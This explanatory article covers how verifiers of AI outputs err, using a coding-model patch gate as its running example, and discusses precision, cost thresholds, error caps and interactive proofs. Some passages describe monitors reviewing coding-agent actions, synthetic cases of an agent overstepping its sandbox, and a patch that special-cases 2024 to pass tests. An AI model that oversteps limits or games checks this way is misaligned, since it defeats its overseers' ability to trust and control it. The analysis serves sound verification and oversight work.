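# False acceptance and false rejection by verifiers that check AI outputs

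## What are the two ways a verifier can be wrong?

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects the output of another system. In artificial intelligence, that system is usually a generative model, such as a language model that writes code or solves mathematics problems. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, a second model or a person. Developers use its verdicts to decide which of the model's outputs to release and which to reward during training, but the verdicts are sometimes wrong.

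Suppose a coding model writes patches, which are small changes to a program's source code meant to fix a reported fault. A test suite, a collection of automatic checks, runs the changed program and compares its behaviour with the expected behaviour. If every test passes, the project merges the patch into its shared code; otherwise it discards the patch. The coding model is the generator, the test suite is the verifier, and the merge step is the gate, which lets through only accepted outputs. Software companies already work roughly this way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every pull request (a proposed code change) inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. This reviewer writes comments and leaves the decision to the change's author, so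 its gate is less strict than a test suite's.

A false acceptance, or soundness error, occurs when the verifier accepts a bad output. A false rejection, or completeness error, occurs when it rejects a good one. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate, r, is the share of good outputs that it rejects. For example, if a coding model submits 1,000 patches, of which 300 are good, a verifier with f = 5% and r = 10% would accept about 35 of the 700 bad patches and reject about 30 of the 300 good ones.

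| | Good patches (300) | Bad patches (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 270 correct acceptances | 35 false acceptances |
| Verifier rejects | 30 false rejections | 665 correct rejections |

### From error rates to precision

Whoever maintains the code never sees the columns of this table, only the rows. The project merges 305 patches, and the practical question is how many of them are good. That share is the precision, here 270 out of 305, or 88.5%. It depends on a third number besides f and r: the base rate p, the share of the generator's outputs that are good before any checking. In general

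precision = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f].

The numerator is the good outputs that the verifier accepts, and the denominator adds the bad ones it accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise multiplies the false acceptance rate by the share of answers that are bad to get the share of all answers that are wrongly accepted. A verifier with a low false acceptance rate f can therefore still accept many bad outputs if nearly all the outputs it checks are bad.

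If the same verifier checks patches from a weaker coding model, or from the same model on harder faults, only 100 patches in 1,000 might be good. It would then accept 90 good patches and 45 bad ones, and its precision would drop to 67%. Its overall accuracy would rise slightly, from 93.5% to 94.5%, because it judges bad patches more accurately than good ones and there are now more bad patches. With a strong generator, the problem shifts to the rejected patches, because a larger share of them are good.

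| Good patches in 1,000 | Accepted: good / bad | Precision | Rejected: good / bad | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 / 45 | 66.7% | 10 / 855 | 98.8% |
| 300 | 270 / 35 | 88.5% | 30 / 665 | 95.7% |
| 900 | 810 / 5 | 99.4% | 90 / 95 | 51.4% |

When 900 patches are good, almost all the patches the project merges are good, but so are close to half of those it rejects.

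The calculation is simpler with odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is good by (1 − r)/f, which is 0.90/0.05 = 18 for this verifier. Odds of 3 to 7 become 54 to 7, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1. For this verifier to reach 99% precision, about 85% of the patches would have to be good before checking.

A deployed system shows why both error rates and the base rate matter. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate model that reviews actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approves or denies each action that would take the agent outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped, for instance by weakening a security setting. That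 puts the false rejection rate r near 0.9% and the false acceptance rate f near 9.7%, though on different data. In an illustrative snapshot of the deployment, the reviewer ruled on 720 actions and denied 7. An r of 0.9% would produce six or seven denials among 720 harmless actions, so the snapshot is equally compatible with nearly every denial being a false rejection and with several being correct. Telling which is true would require knowing the share of dangerous actions in real traffic, where they are so rare that the team used synthetic cases to test for them.

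### Why one rate alone means little

Either error is easy to eliminate if the other does not matter. A verifier that rejects every patch has f = 0, and one that accepts every patch has r = 0. In *Soundness and completeness*, an essay on program analysis tools, Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a bank that stops all card fraud by refusing all transactions. The claim that a verifier "never accepts a bad output" is therefore uninformative unless we also know how much good output it accepts.

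The overall error rate, which combines the two, is not much better. The verifier in the running example makes 65 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts. Another verifier could make 65 mistakes that are all false rejections, so that every patch the project merged would be good, while a third could make 65 that are all false acceptances, for a precision of 82%. Real verifiers can be this lopsided. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct, a difference that the overall error rate would have hidden.

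Eliminating one kind of error can cause many errors of the other kind, even in a verifier designed to be useful. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that judges reasoning steps one at a time and has a finite list of candidate verifiers. If the learner may err in both directions, it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A learner that must never accept a bad step can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it, and a mistaken rejection may eliminate only one candidate. For some lists of 1,024 candidates, this means up to 1,023 mistakes, all false rejections, compared with about 10 under the majority rule. This is a worst case, and some classes of verifier allow far fewer mistakes, according to the paper.

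### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers score an output before accepting or rejecting it. A model that reviews patches might rate each one from 0 to 1, and the gate accepts every patch above some threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer bad patches through but rejects more good ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the acceptance rate for good outputs (1 − r) against the acceptance rate for bad outputs (f) as the threshold changes.

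*How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* gives an early example, an automatic grader called Qaviar that marks short answers right or wrong. At a threshold of 0, Qaviar accepts every answer, which puts it in the top right corner of the plot. At a threshold of 1, it rejects every answer, which puts it in the bottom left corner. At 0.25, it accepts 93.6% of the correct answers and 6.6% of the incorrect ones. A perfect grader would be in the top left corner. A grader that accepted a fixed fraction of answers at random would fall on the diagonal, where f equals 1 − r and precision equals the base rate.

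The height of a point above the diagonal is 1 − f − r, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 0.85 for the verifier in the running example and 0.87 for Qaviar at that threshold. A verifier with a negative index does worse than chance, and reversing every verdict would improve it.

The curve also shows how changing the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Suppose a stricter setting moves the patch verifier from f = 5%, r = 10% to f = 1%, r = 30%. If 300 of 1,000 patches are good, the project now merges 210 good patches instead of 270 and 7 bad ones instead of 35, and precision rises from 88.5% to 96.8%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which the curve doesn't show. A better verifier has a curve closer to the top left corner, so f can fall without a rise in r.

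A test suite only passes or fails a patch, so it has no setting of this kind, but its designers can still change its error rates by adding tests. Because a patch must pass every test, an extra test can never raise f or lower r. Designers can adjust a model reviewer through its written instructions. The OpenAI team behind the code reviewer varied its guidelines from reporting only the most critical breaking issues to sharing as many findings as possible, and traced a curve of the bugs found against the share of reports that were right.

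A change in the base rate alone does not shift a ROC curve, because each axis is a share within the good outputs or within the bad ones. A change in the kind of outputs does, since bad patches with subtle faults pass tests that crude ones would fail. f and r therefore always depend on both the verifier and the population of outputs it checks.

### "False positive", "sound" and "complete"

Most of the literature uses other terms for the two errors, and uses them inconsistently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in language model training, uses "false positive" for cases where the verifier rewards a wrong answer. Here a positive is an accepted output, so a false positive is a false acceptance. In bug-finding, a positive is a reported bug, so a false positive is a report about correct code. If a gate blocks reported code, this amounts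 to a false rejection. "False alarm" usually means a false positive in the bug-finding sense, but the work on Qaviar uses it for incorrect answers that the grader accepted.

"Precision" and "recall" (the share of all positives that the procedure finds) flip in the same way. For the 1,000 patches of the running example, counting each rejection as one bug report:

| Quantity | If an accepted good patch is the target | If a rejected bad patch is the target |
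|---|---|---|
| Precision | 270 of 305 (88.5%) | 665 of 695 (95.7%) |
| Recall | 270 of 300 (90%) | 665 of 700 (95%) |

The OpenAI team uses the right-hand column's definitions when it says that it favoured precision over recall in its code reviewer. It means that the reviewer makes few spurious complaints but misses some bugs. A reader using the left-hand column's definitions would conclude that the reviewer was strict, when the team had made it lenient.

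Meyer wrote his essay to clear up this confusion and advises against using "false positive" in program analysis. He calls an analysis sound if it rejects every violation and complete if it accepts everything desirable. Both terms depend on people first deciding which cases count as desirable. In one of his examples, a tool wrongly labels live code as dead, meaning that the program can never execute it. In a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, this mistake produces a spurious warning, so the tool is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes something the program needs, so the tool is unsound. He therefore names the four cells of the table accepted desirables, missed violations, false alarms and caught violations.

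In his essay, Meyer uses "precision" to mean the share of rejections that are correct, which is 95.7% here. He measures a graded form of soundness by the share of accepted cases that are good. That share is 88.5%, and it is what "precision" means for the gate. He also equates graded soundness with recall, the share of violations caught, which is 95%. These two measures of soundness generally differ, though both reach 100% when the analyser misses nothing.

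What "sound" means depends on what a procedure is taken to assert. Meyer calls an analyser sound if it reports all errors. A reader of his essay objected that logicians seem at first to mean the reverse, since they call a system sound if it proves only true statements. Meyer replied that "whatever passes is free of errors" and "whatever has an error fails to pass" are the same statement. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis (2016) notes that a sound static analysis, which examines code without running it, usually means one that catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which watches the program run, means one that warns only of true bugs. The static analysis is sound with respect to the claim that the program is safe, and the dynamic analysis with respect to the claim that the bug is real. This is why Smaragdakis remarks that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".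 Xie, Naik and colleagues point out in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* that compiler writers call an optimisation sound if it preserves the meaning of the program.

The terms "soundness error" and "completeness error" come from interactive proofs, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier that uses random choices to test a claim. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) describes them as the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative, which agrees with Gupta and Joshi's usage and is the opposite of the bug-finder's. But this soundness error is a stronger notion than f. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the acceptance of a false claim even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially. In all six families of interactive tasks in its benchmark, this probability is below 2⁻²³, about one in eight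 million, whatever the prover does. An f of 5% is an average over the bad patches that a generator happened to write, so it gives no assurance about a patch that someone wrote to get past the tests.

### Good as meant and good as specified

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs are good. A verifier checks outputs against a specification, which can differ from what its designer wanted. For example, a bug report might describe wrong dates in leap years, while the test suite checks only the year 2024. A patch that adds a special case for 2024 would pass. The test suite would have applied its specification correctly, but it would have falsely accepted a patch that is bad by the designer's intention. False rejections can arise in the same way, for example when a test requires an error message to match exact wording that nobody cares about.

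A verifier can therefore have f = 0 and r = 0 against its specification and still let all 35 bad patches of the running example through. Running the same tests more carefully would not stop any of them. The same problem occurs in mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant whose core program, the kernel, checks formal proofs step by step. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Similarly, a checker that correctly follows an instruction to compare strings will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", because matching text is a poor test of whether two answers are equal.

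When a verifier is used as a gate, its errors should be judged against what the designer intended, which is harder to pin down than the specification. Gupta and Joshi observe that this intention is a choice, since accepting a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance only if the reasoning matters. Theoretical work often makes the choice by definition. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define a verifier's soundness and completeness relative to a "gold standard" set of correct solutions, and accept that the verifier cannot confirm a legitimate solution outside that set. For software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that a program has a single true standard of correct behaviour, because engineers and users may disagree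 about it, and for practical purposes lets the pull request's author decide.

That is workable, but it carries the author's blind spots into the measurement. The 99.1% approval rate of OpenAI's reviewer for agent actions is based on counting an action as good if a user approved it. Yet one reason Trębacz and colleagues give for building the reviewer is that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. Some of the 0.9% it refused may therefore have deserved refusal, and it may have approved other actions that it should have refused.

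## Why does wrongly accepting usually cost more, and how strict should the gate be?

A false acceptance usually does more harm than a false rejection, so the project that merges the coding model's patches can't simply choose the verifier that makes the fewest mistakes. Meyer advises makers of program analysis tools who can't avoid both errors to tolerate false alarms, because they do less damage than missed errors. Whether his advice applies to a particular gate depends on what happens after the verdict.

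### After the verdict

When the test suite rejects a good patch, the coding model can submit another, or a maintainer can read the rejected one and merge it by hand. The project loses some time and computing power. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* (2026), a mathematical study of systems that generate answers until one passes, states that "rejected correct answers cost throughput, not precision". This no longer holds if the verifier rejects every good answer to a question, a possibility that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) raise in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, though they do not know whether it arises in practice. A bad patch may do damage as soon as the project merges it. Reverting the patch is enough if it only displayed a date wrongly, but will not bring back customer records that it deleted.

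How much this matters depends on the stakes of a single decision. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), calls a setting low-stakes if a few of an AI system's decisions can't matter much. Then only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In his formal version, ρ is the largest difference any one decision can make to the outcome, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than about ρk√T compared with an aligned one. This bound is meaningful only if ρk, the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small relative to everything at stake.

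A project can make a similar estimate for its gate. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 patches a week and accepts 35 bad ones, and the maintainers take four weeks on average to find and revert each bad patch. The code then contains about 140 bad patches at any time. If the worst any of them can do is garble a report, the project can tolerate them and add a test for each fault it finds. The setting is high-stakes if any one of them could wipe the database, because the maintainers might not revert it before it did.

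Reversibility does not always favour a strict gate, because a rejection can also be final. For example, a fix for a security hole is worth little if it arrives after the attack. Many acceptances that are each easy to undo can also add up to a change that is hard to undo. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great harm there if people did not understand where the steps were leading. A gate that judges patches one at a time does not protect against this.

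The two errors also differ in how soon people notice them. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults", a principle they credit to E. Glaser, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to shut out someone entitled to access, and people quickly notice. If the system instead grants access unless a rule forbids it, a mistake tends to let someone in, and normal use may never reveal it. Similarly, a falsely accepted patch has, by definition, passed every test in the suite, so rerunning the suite will not expose it.

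Saltzer and Schroeder also consider recording breaches instead of preventing them. In their example, a thief can open a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock only by damaging the cabinet, so the next user will know about the break-in. They say computer systems rarely rely on this because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the traces. For the same reason, a log of merged patches is a poor substitute for a strict gate unless someone can later tell which patches were bad.

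The argument from visibility assumes that someone wanted the rejected output and knew it was good. A user who cannot open her own file knows that something is wrong. But when a gate discards one of the coding model's patches and takes the next, nobody may ever read the discarded one, and the false rejection is as invisible as a false acceptance. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a verifier that could miss both kinds of error. It accepts responses that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a costly oracle that knows the right answer. The oracle's answers are then used to adjust the thresholds. If the oracle never saw accepted responses, an overly permissive threshold could keep letting wrong ones through uncorrected. The algorithm therefore also sends the oracle some of the responses it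 would otherwise have accepted or rejected outright. A gate needs similar spot checks if nobody complains about its rejections.

False rejections can do damage even though they are visible. Meyer's "golden rule" is that false alarms kill an analyser, because programmers stop using it when they have to sift through too many irrelevant warnings. Similarly, if maintainers bypass a strict gate, it no longer stops bad outputs.

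Finally, later work builds on what the gate accepted. Suppose a new feature relies on five merged patches. With the verifier from the running example, 88.5% of merged patches are good, so if faults are independent, the probability that all five are good is only 54%. At a precision of 96.8%, it is 85%. A fault also takes more work to remove once other code depends on it. But heavy use exposes faults, and a broken function that fifty others call will probably fail within days. The damaging faults are those in widely used code that appear only under rare conditions. A false rejection can also delay later work if other patches were waiting for the rejected one.

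### The threshold rule

Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Let q be the probability that a particular output is good, given everything the verifier knows about it. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of qR. Accepting is cheaper if (1 − q)A < qR, which is the same as

q > A/(A + R).

If both errors are equally harmful, the gate should accept any output that is more likely good than bad. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the gate should accept only outputs that are more than 90% likely to be good. At 99 times the harm, the threshold rises to 99%, and the gate should reject a patch that has a 98% chance of being good. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and points out that a bank can rationally refuse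 a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

A is how much worse it is to accept a bad output than to reject it, and R is how much worse it is to reject a good output than to accept it. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. In a widely used German credit dataset, the bank's costs are 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so Elkan argues that both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. A consistent table would list refusals as 0, a good loan as a gain of 1 and a bad loan as a loss of 5. Both tables give a threshold of 5/6, but the original misstates the bank's overall gain or loss. The threshold would be wrong if the bank counted the lost profit twice, as a penalty for refusing a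 good customer and as a gain from lending to one. R would then be 2, and the threshold would fall to 5/7.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. For a transaction of x dollars, the cost of wrongly accepting, A, is therefore x + 20, and the cost of wrongly rejecting, R, is 0.02x + 20.

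| Transaction | A | R | Approve if the probability that it is legitimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $20.20 | 60% |
| $100 | $120 | $22 | 85% |
| $10,000 | $10,020 | $220 | 98% |

A project that applies one threshold to every patch will be too strict with documentation fixes or too lenient with changes to the login code.

The same rule appears in proposals for scoring language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends instructing models in tests to answer only if their confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With R = 1 and A = t/(1 − t), the threshold A/(A + R) equals t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. At t = 0.75, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests stated scoring rules on open language models, uses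 3.

Telling a model how bad each kind of error is does not ensure that it acts on that information. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty that its prompts stated for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed level, as it should, since a higher penalty does not make an answer less likely to be right. But the models kept answering even when the penalty far outweighed the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that such a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. Both studies concern models that answer questions rather than review patches, but they suggest that a reviewer may remain far too lenient even when told that a bad merge does 99 times as much harm as losing a good patch.

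A safer design asks the reviewer for a score and applies the threshold outside the model. Elkan similarly recommends training classifiers in the ordinary way, then using their probabilities to compute the decision with the lowest expected loss. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. He notes that a simple and common type, the naive Bayesian classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to find by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. For example, if only 90% of the patches that a reviewer scores at 0.99 are good, that score falls well short of a 99% threshold.

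The probability q also changes with the base rate. Elkan proves a formula for correcting it, assuming that the good outputs look the same as before and so do the bad ones. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old base odds. Suppose a patch has a 95% chance of being good when 300 patches in 1,000 are good. Its odds are 19 to 1. If only 100 in 1,000 are good, the same patch's odds shrink by a factor of 3.9, and its chance of being good drops to 83%. A gate with a 90% threshold should now reject it.

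### A strict and a lenient verifier

A test suite gives no probability for each patch, so the project has to compare whole verifiers by their total cost. Suppose the project can choose between a strict suite, with f = 1% and r = 30%, and a lenient one, with f = 10% and r = 5%. On the 300 good and 700 bad patches, the strict suite makes 7 false acceptances and 90 false rejections, for a total cost of 7A + 90R. The lenient one makes 70 and 15, for a total of 70A + 15R. The strict suite therefore has the lower total cost if A is more than 75/63, or about 1.2, times R, even though it makes 97 mistakes and the lenient one makes 85.

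Merging nothing would cost 300R, which is less than the cost of using the strict suite once A exceeds 30R. The threshold rule gives the same answer, because 96.8% (30/31) of the patches that the strict suite accepts are good. At A = 99R, neither suite is good enough to use. With r still at 30%, f would have to fall below about 0.3% for merging the accepted patches to be worthwhile.

Both break-even points are proportional to the base odds p/(1 − p), so they rise steeply as the coding model improves.

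| Good patches in 1,000 | Strict: false acceptances / false rejections | Lenient: false acceptances / false rejections | Strict beats lenient if A exceeds | Merging nothing beats strict if A exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 / 30 | 90 / 5 | 0.31R | 7.8R |
| 300 | 7 / 90 | 70 / 15 | 1.2R | 30R |
| 500 | 5 / 150 | 50 / 25 | 2.8R | 70R |
| 900 | 1 / 270 | 10 / 45 | 25R | 630R |

With a weak coding model, the strict suite is the better choice even if a false rejection does three times as much harm as a false acceptance, because there are so many bad patches to stop. With a strong model, the strict suite rejects 225 more good patches than the lenient one to stop nine more bad ones, which is worthwhile only if each bad patch is very harmful. A project that keeps the same gate while its coding model improves may end up too strict. This calculation assumes f and r stay fixed, but subtler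 faults could raise both f and A.

This comparison generalizes to a smooth ROC curve, where the cost is lowest at the point with slope (1 − p)A/(pR). When bad patches are common or accepting one is costly, this slope is steep, so the lowest-cost point is towards the left of the curve, where f is low. With 300 good patches and equal costs, the target slope is 7/3. The curve for this example has only three known points: the strict suite, the lenient suite and the original verifier with f = 5% and r = 10%. The slope is 5 between the strict suite and the original, and 1 between the original and the lenient suite. Because 7/3 lies between these slopes, the original verifier has the lowest cost of the three, and this remains true as long as A is between 0.43R and 2.1R.

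Stroebl and colleagues had language models write solutions to short programming problems until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct solution earned 1 point, and a falsely accepted one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy for a weak model was not to attempt the problem at all, which corresponds to the last column of the table. They offer no evidence of which penalty applies to any real deployment, and they note that the harm done by bugs is hard to compare with the labour that correct code saves.

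### Capping false acceptances

The designer can also choose a verifier without assigning a cost to each kind of error, by setting a cap on f, often written α, and choosing the verifier with the lowest r among those whose f is within the cap. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used for hypothesis tests. With a cap of 1%, the project uses the strict suite. With a cap of 10%, it uses the lenient one.

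The standard motivation comes from medicine. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) contrasts telling a healthy person that they are ill, which causes anxiety and expense, with telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, which may lead to the patient's death. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, adds that some of these consequences, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to assign precise values to. Clinicians therefore set the accuracy they require for one group of patients and do as well as they can for the other. For language models too, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match penalties to real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

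A cap still implies a ratio of A to R, as the table shows. When 300 patches in 1,000 are good, a project that insists on the strict suite acts as if A were between 1.2R and 30R. When 900 are good, the same choice implies a range from 25R to 630R. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve capped problems by solving cost-weighted ones. A cap does change the judgement people have to make. Maintainers who could never agree on how to value a leaked customer record may be able to agree on how often they would tolerate a leak.

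How often bad patches get through depends on both f and how many bad patches arrive. At 700 bad patches a week, a verifier with f = 1% accepts 364 a year. If every bad patch could cause a leak and the project will tolerate one leak a year, f has to be no higher than about 1 in 36,400. Showing that f is this low also takes far more testing. To be 95% confident that f is below 1%, the project could check that the verifier rejects all of 299 randomly chosen bad patches. For 1 in 36,400, it would need about 109,000 patches, all rejected.

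A gate that meets the cap on past data may exceed it on new data. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to detect 95% of one group in the training data detected fewer than 95% on average in new cases. Tuning favours settings that happened to do well on the training sample, so part of their apparent accuracy is luck. To correct for this, Huang describes adjusting the threshold so that the cap holds either on average or with a specified high probability. The second is better for a severe harm, because a cap that holds only on average leaves a considerable chance that the one gate a project uses will exceed it.

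Minimising expected cost suits errors that are frequent, small and reversible. The project can estimate A from the time maintainers spend reverting bad patches and R from the delay rejections cause, and it can revise both as it learns. For harms that nobody can estimate, the calculation looks more precise than it is. If A might be anywhere between 10R and 10,000R, the threshold might be anywhere between 91% and 99.99%, so whoever picks a value for A is in effect picking the threshold. A cap is more suitable for these harms, especially if they are irreversible or fall on people outside the project.

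The weakness of a cap is that it doesn't limit r. If α is very low, the only verifier that satisfies it may reject nearly every good patch, and the method will still select that verifier. Designers can limit this loss by applying the cap only where it is needed. The project could apply it to patches that touch payments or delete data, send the uncertain ones to a human reviewer, and use the A/(A + R) rule for all other patches.

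## What does each error do to a guarantee?

A cap on f holds only for bad patches like those the project tested. Interactive proofs give a stronger guarantee, which holds no matter who or what produced the output. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) dates them to a 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff.

In an interactive proof, the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has limited time, but it can toss coins and base its questions on the results. Shu and colleagues give the example of a prover that claims two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. To test this, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a prover with unlimited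 power can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled graph could have come from either one, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time.

### Some prover and every prover

Let ε_c be the completeness error and ε_s the soundness error. The two conditions on the verifier V are:

- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every true claim, V accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
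- Soundness: for every prover P and every false claim, V accepts with probability at most ε_s.

One round of the graph test has ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1/2.

Completeness requires only that the verifier accept true claims from one honest prover that always argues well. The verifier may still reject a true claim that another prover argues badly. Soundness must hold against every prover, including one that has read the verifier's program and searched for a weakness in it.

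The probabilities also differ from f and r, which are shares of a population of outputs. In the soundness condition, the claim and the prover are fixed, and the probability comes from the verifier's coin flips. A test suite that always runs the same tests flips no coins, so it either always accepts a given bad patch or never does. If it accepts 35 of 700 bad patches, f is 5%, but its soundness error is 100%, because a prover can submit one of those 35 and succeed every time. Even a suite that has rejected 109,000 bad patches in a row may have a weakness that a prover can exploit every time, so a sample cannot rule out a soundness error of 100%.

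A bound on the soundness error therefore has to come from an argument about how the verifier works. Suppose a patch speeds up a matrix multiplication routine, and a program has to check each product C = AB that the routine returns. The program can draw a random vector v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes much less computation than multiplying A by B again. If C is wrong, the comparison fails with probability at least 1/2, whichever entries are wrong, provided that the routine fixes C before the program draws v. This guarantee follows from algebra and needs no sample of wrong products. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention this test, due to Freivalds, as one source of checks with a guaranteed chance of catching a false claim.

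### Repeating the test

A soundness error of 1/2 is too high for a gate, but repetition reduces it quickly. If the verifier runs 20 rounds of the graph test with fresh coins and accepts only if the prover passes them all, it accepts a false claim with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. It still always accepts a true claim, because the honest prover never fails a round.

Requiring the prover to pass all 20 rounds works badly if an honest prover sometimes fails. If it fails each round independently with probability 5%, it passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the verifier rejects 64% of its true claims. The remedy is to accept a claim when the share of rounds passed exceeds a threshold set between the 50% that a cheating prover passes on average and the 95% that the honest one does.

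| Rounds | Passes required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of rejecting the honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.95 in a million | 64% |
| 20 | 17 | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 35 | 0.69 in a million | 1.4% |
| 60 | 49 | 0.38 in a million | 0.004% |

With 20 rounds, lowering the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. With more rounds, both can fall, because each prover's share of passed rounds settles closer to its average. This is why the definition of an interactive proof can allow both errors to be as large as 1/3. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues note in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (1989) that the verifier can run many copies of the proof and follow the majority, which makes both errors exponentially small.

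The calculation requires the verifier to make new random choices in every round, so that a cheating prover's chance of passing each round stays at 1/2 whatever happened before. Rerunning a fixed test suite adds no new randomness, and repeated verdicts from one model also tend to share mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to a person who questions a language model about a claim and sometimes makes mistakes. Before each check, the person needs a figure q, the highest probability with which a false claim could pass it. They keep a running total of evidence, which starts at 1 and is divided by q after each pass. They reject the claim after any failure and accept it when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of false acceptance they will tolerate. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the total by 1/q with probability at most q and otherwise reduces it to zero, so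 the total does not rise on average. Because it starts at 1, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This holds even if the rounds are not independent and the model adapts its answers as it goes.

A person who misreads a check may pass a false claim, which raises q. If a check done correctly catches a false claim at least 10% of the time, and the person does it correctly at least 99% of the time, q is 1 − 0.99 × 0.10, or 0.901. With δ = 5%, the person needs 29 passes. The method guarantees that a true claim passes only if the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. If the model always does its part, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.99²⁹, or 75%. If each check catches a false claim only 1% of the time, the person needs 302 passes, and the guarantee for a true claim drops to 5%. Requiring many weak checks therefore protects against false claims but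 weakens the guarantee for true ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated the reviewer with a second language model, so their work leaves open how reliably people do such checks.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser checks the claim by drawing requirements at random from a full list. One requirement might be that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. If the list has 300 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each draw has a 1/300 chance of finding the conflict, and the organiser would do better to go through the whole list. Random checks save work only when a false claim is wrong in many places. They are similarly unlikely to catch a patch that fails on a single rare input.

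### Which error can disappear entirely?

Furer and colleagues proved that any class of claims with an interactive proof also has one with perfect completeness, meaning an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Perfect soundness, meaning the verifier never accepts a false claim, is possible only for claims in NP. Every true claim in NP has a short certificate that a program can check quickly without using randomness. For example, a filled-in sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution.

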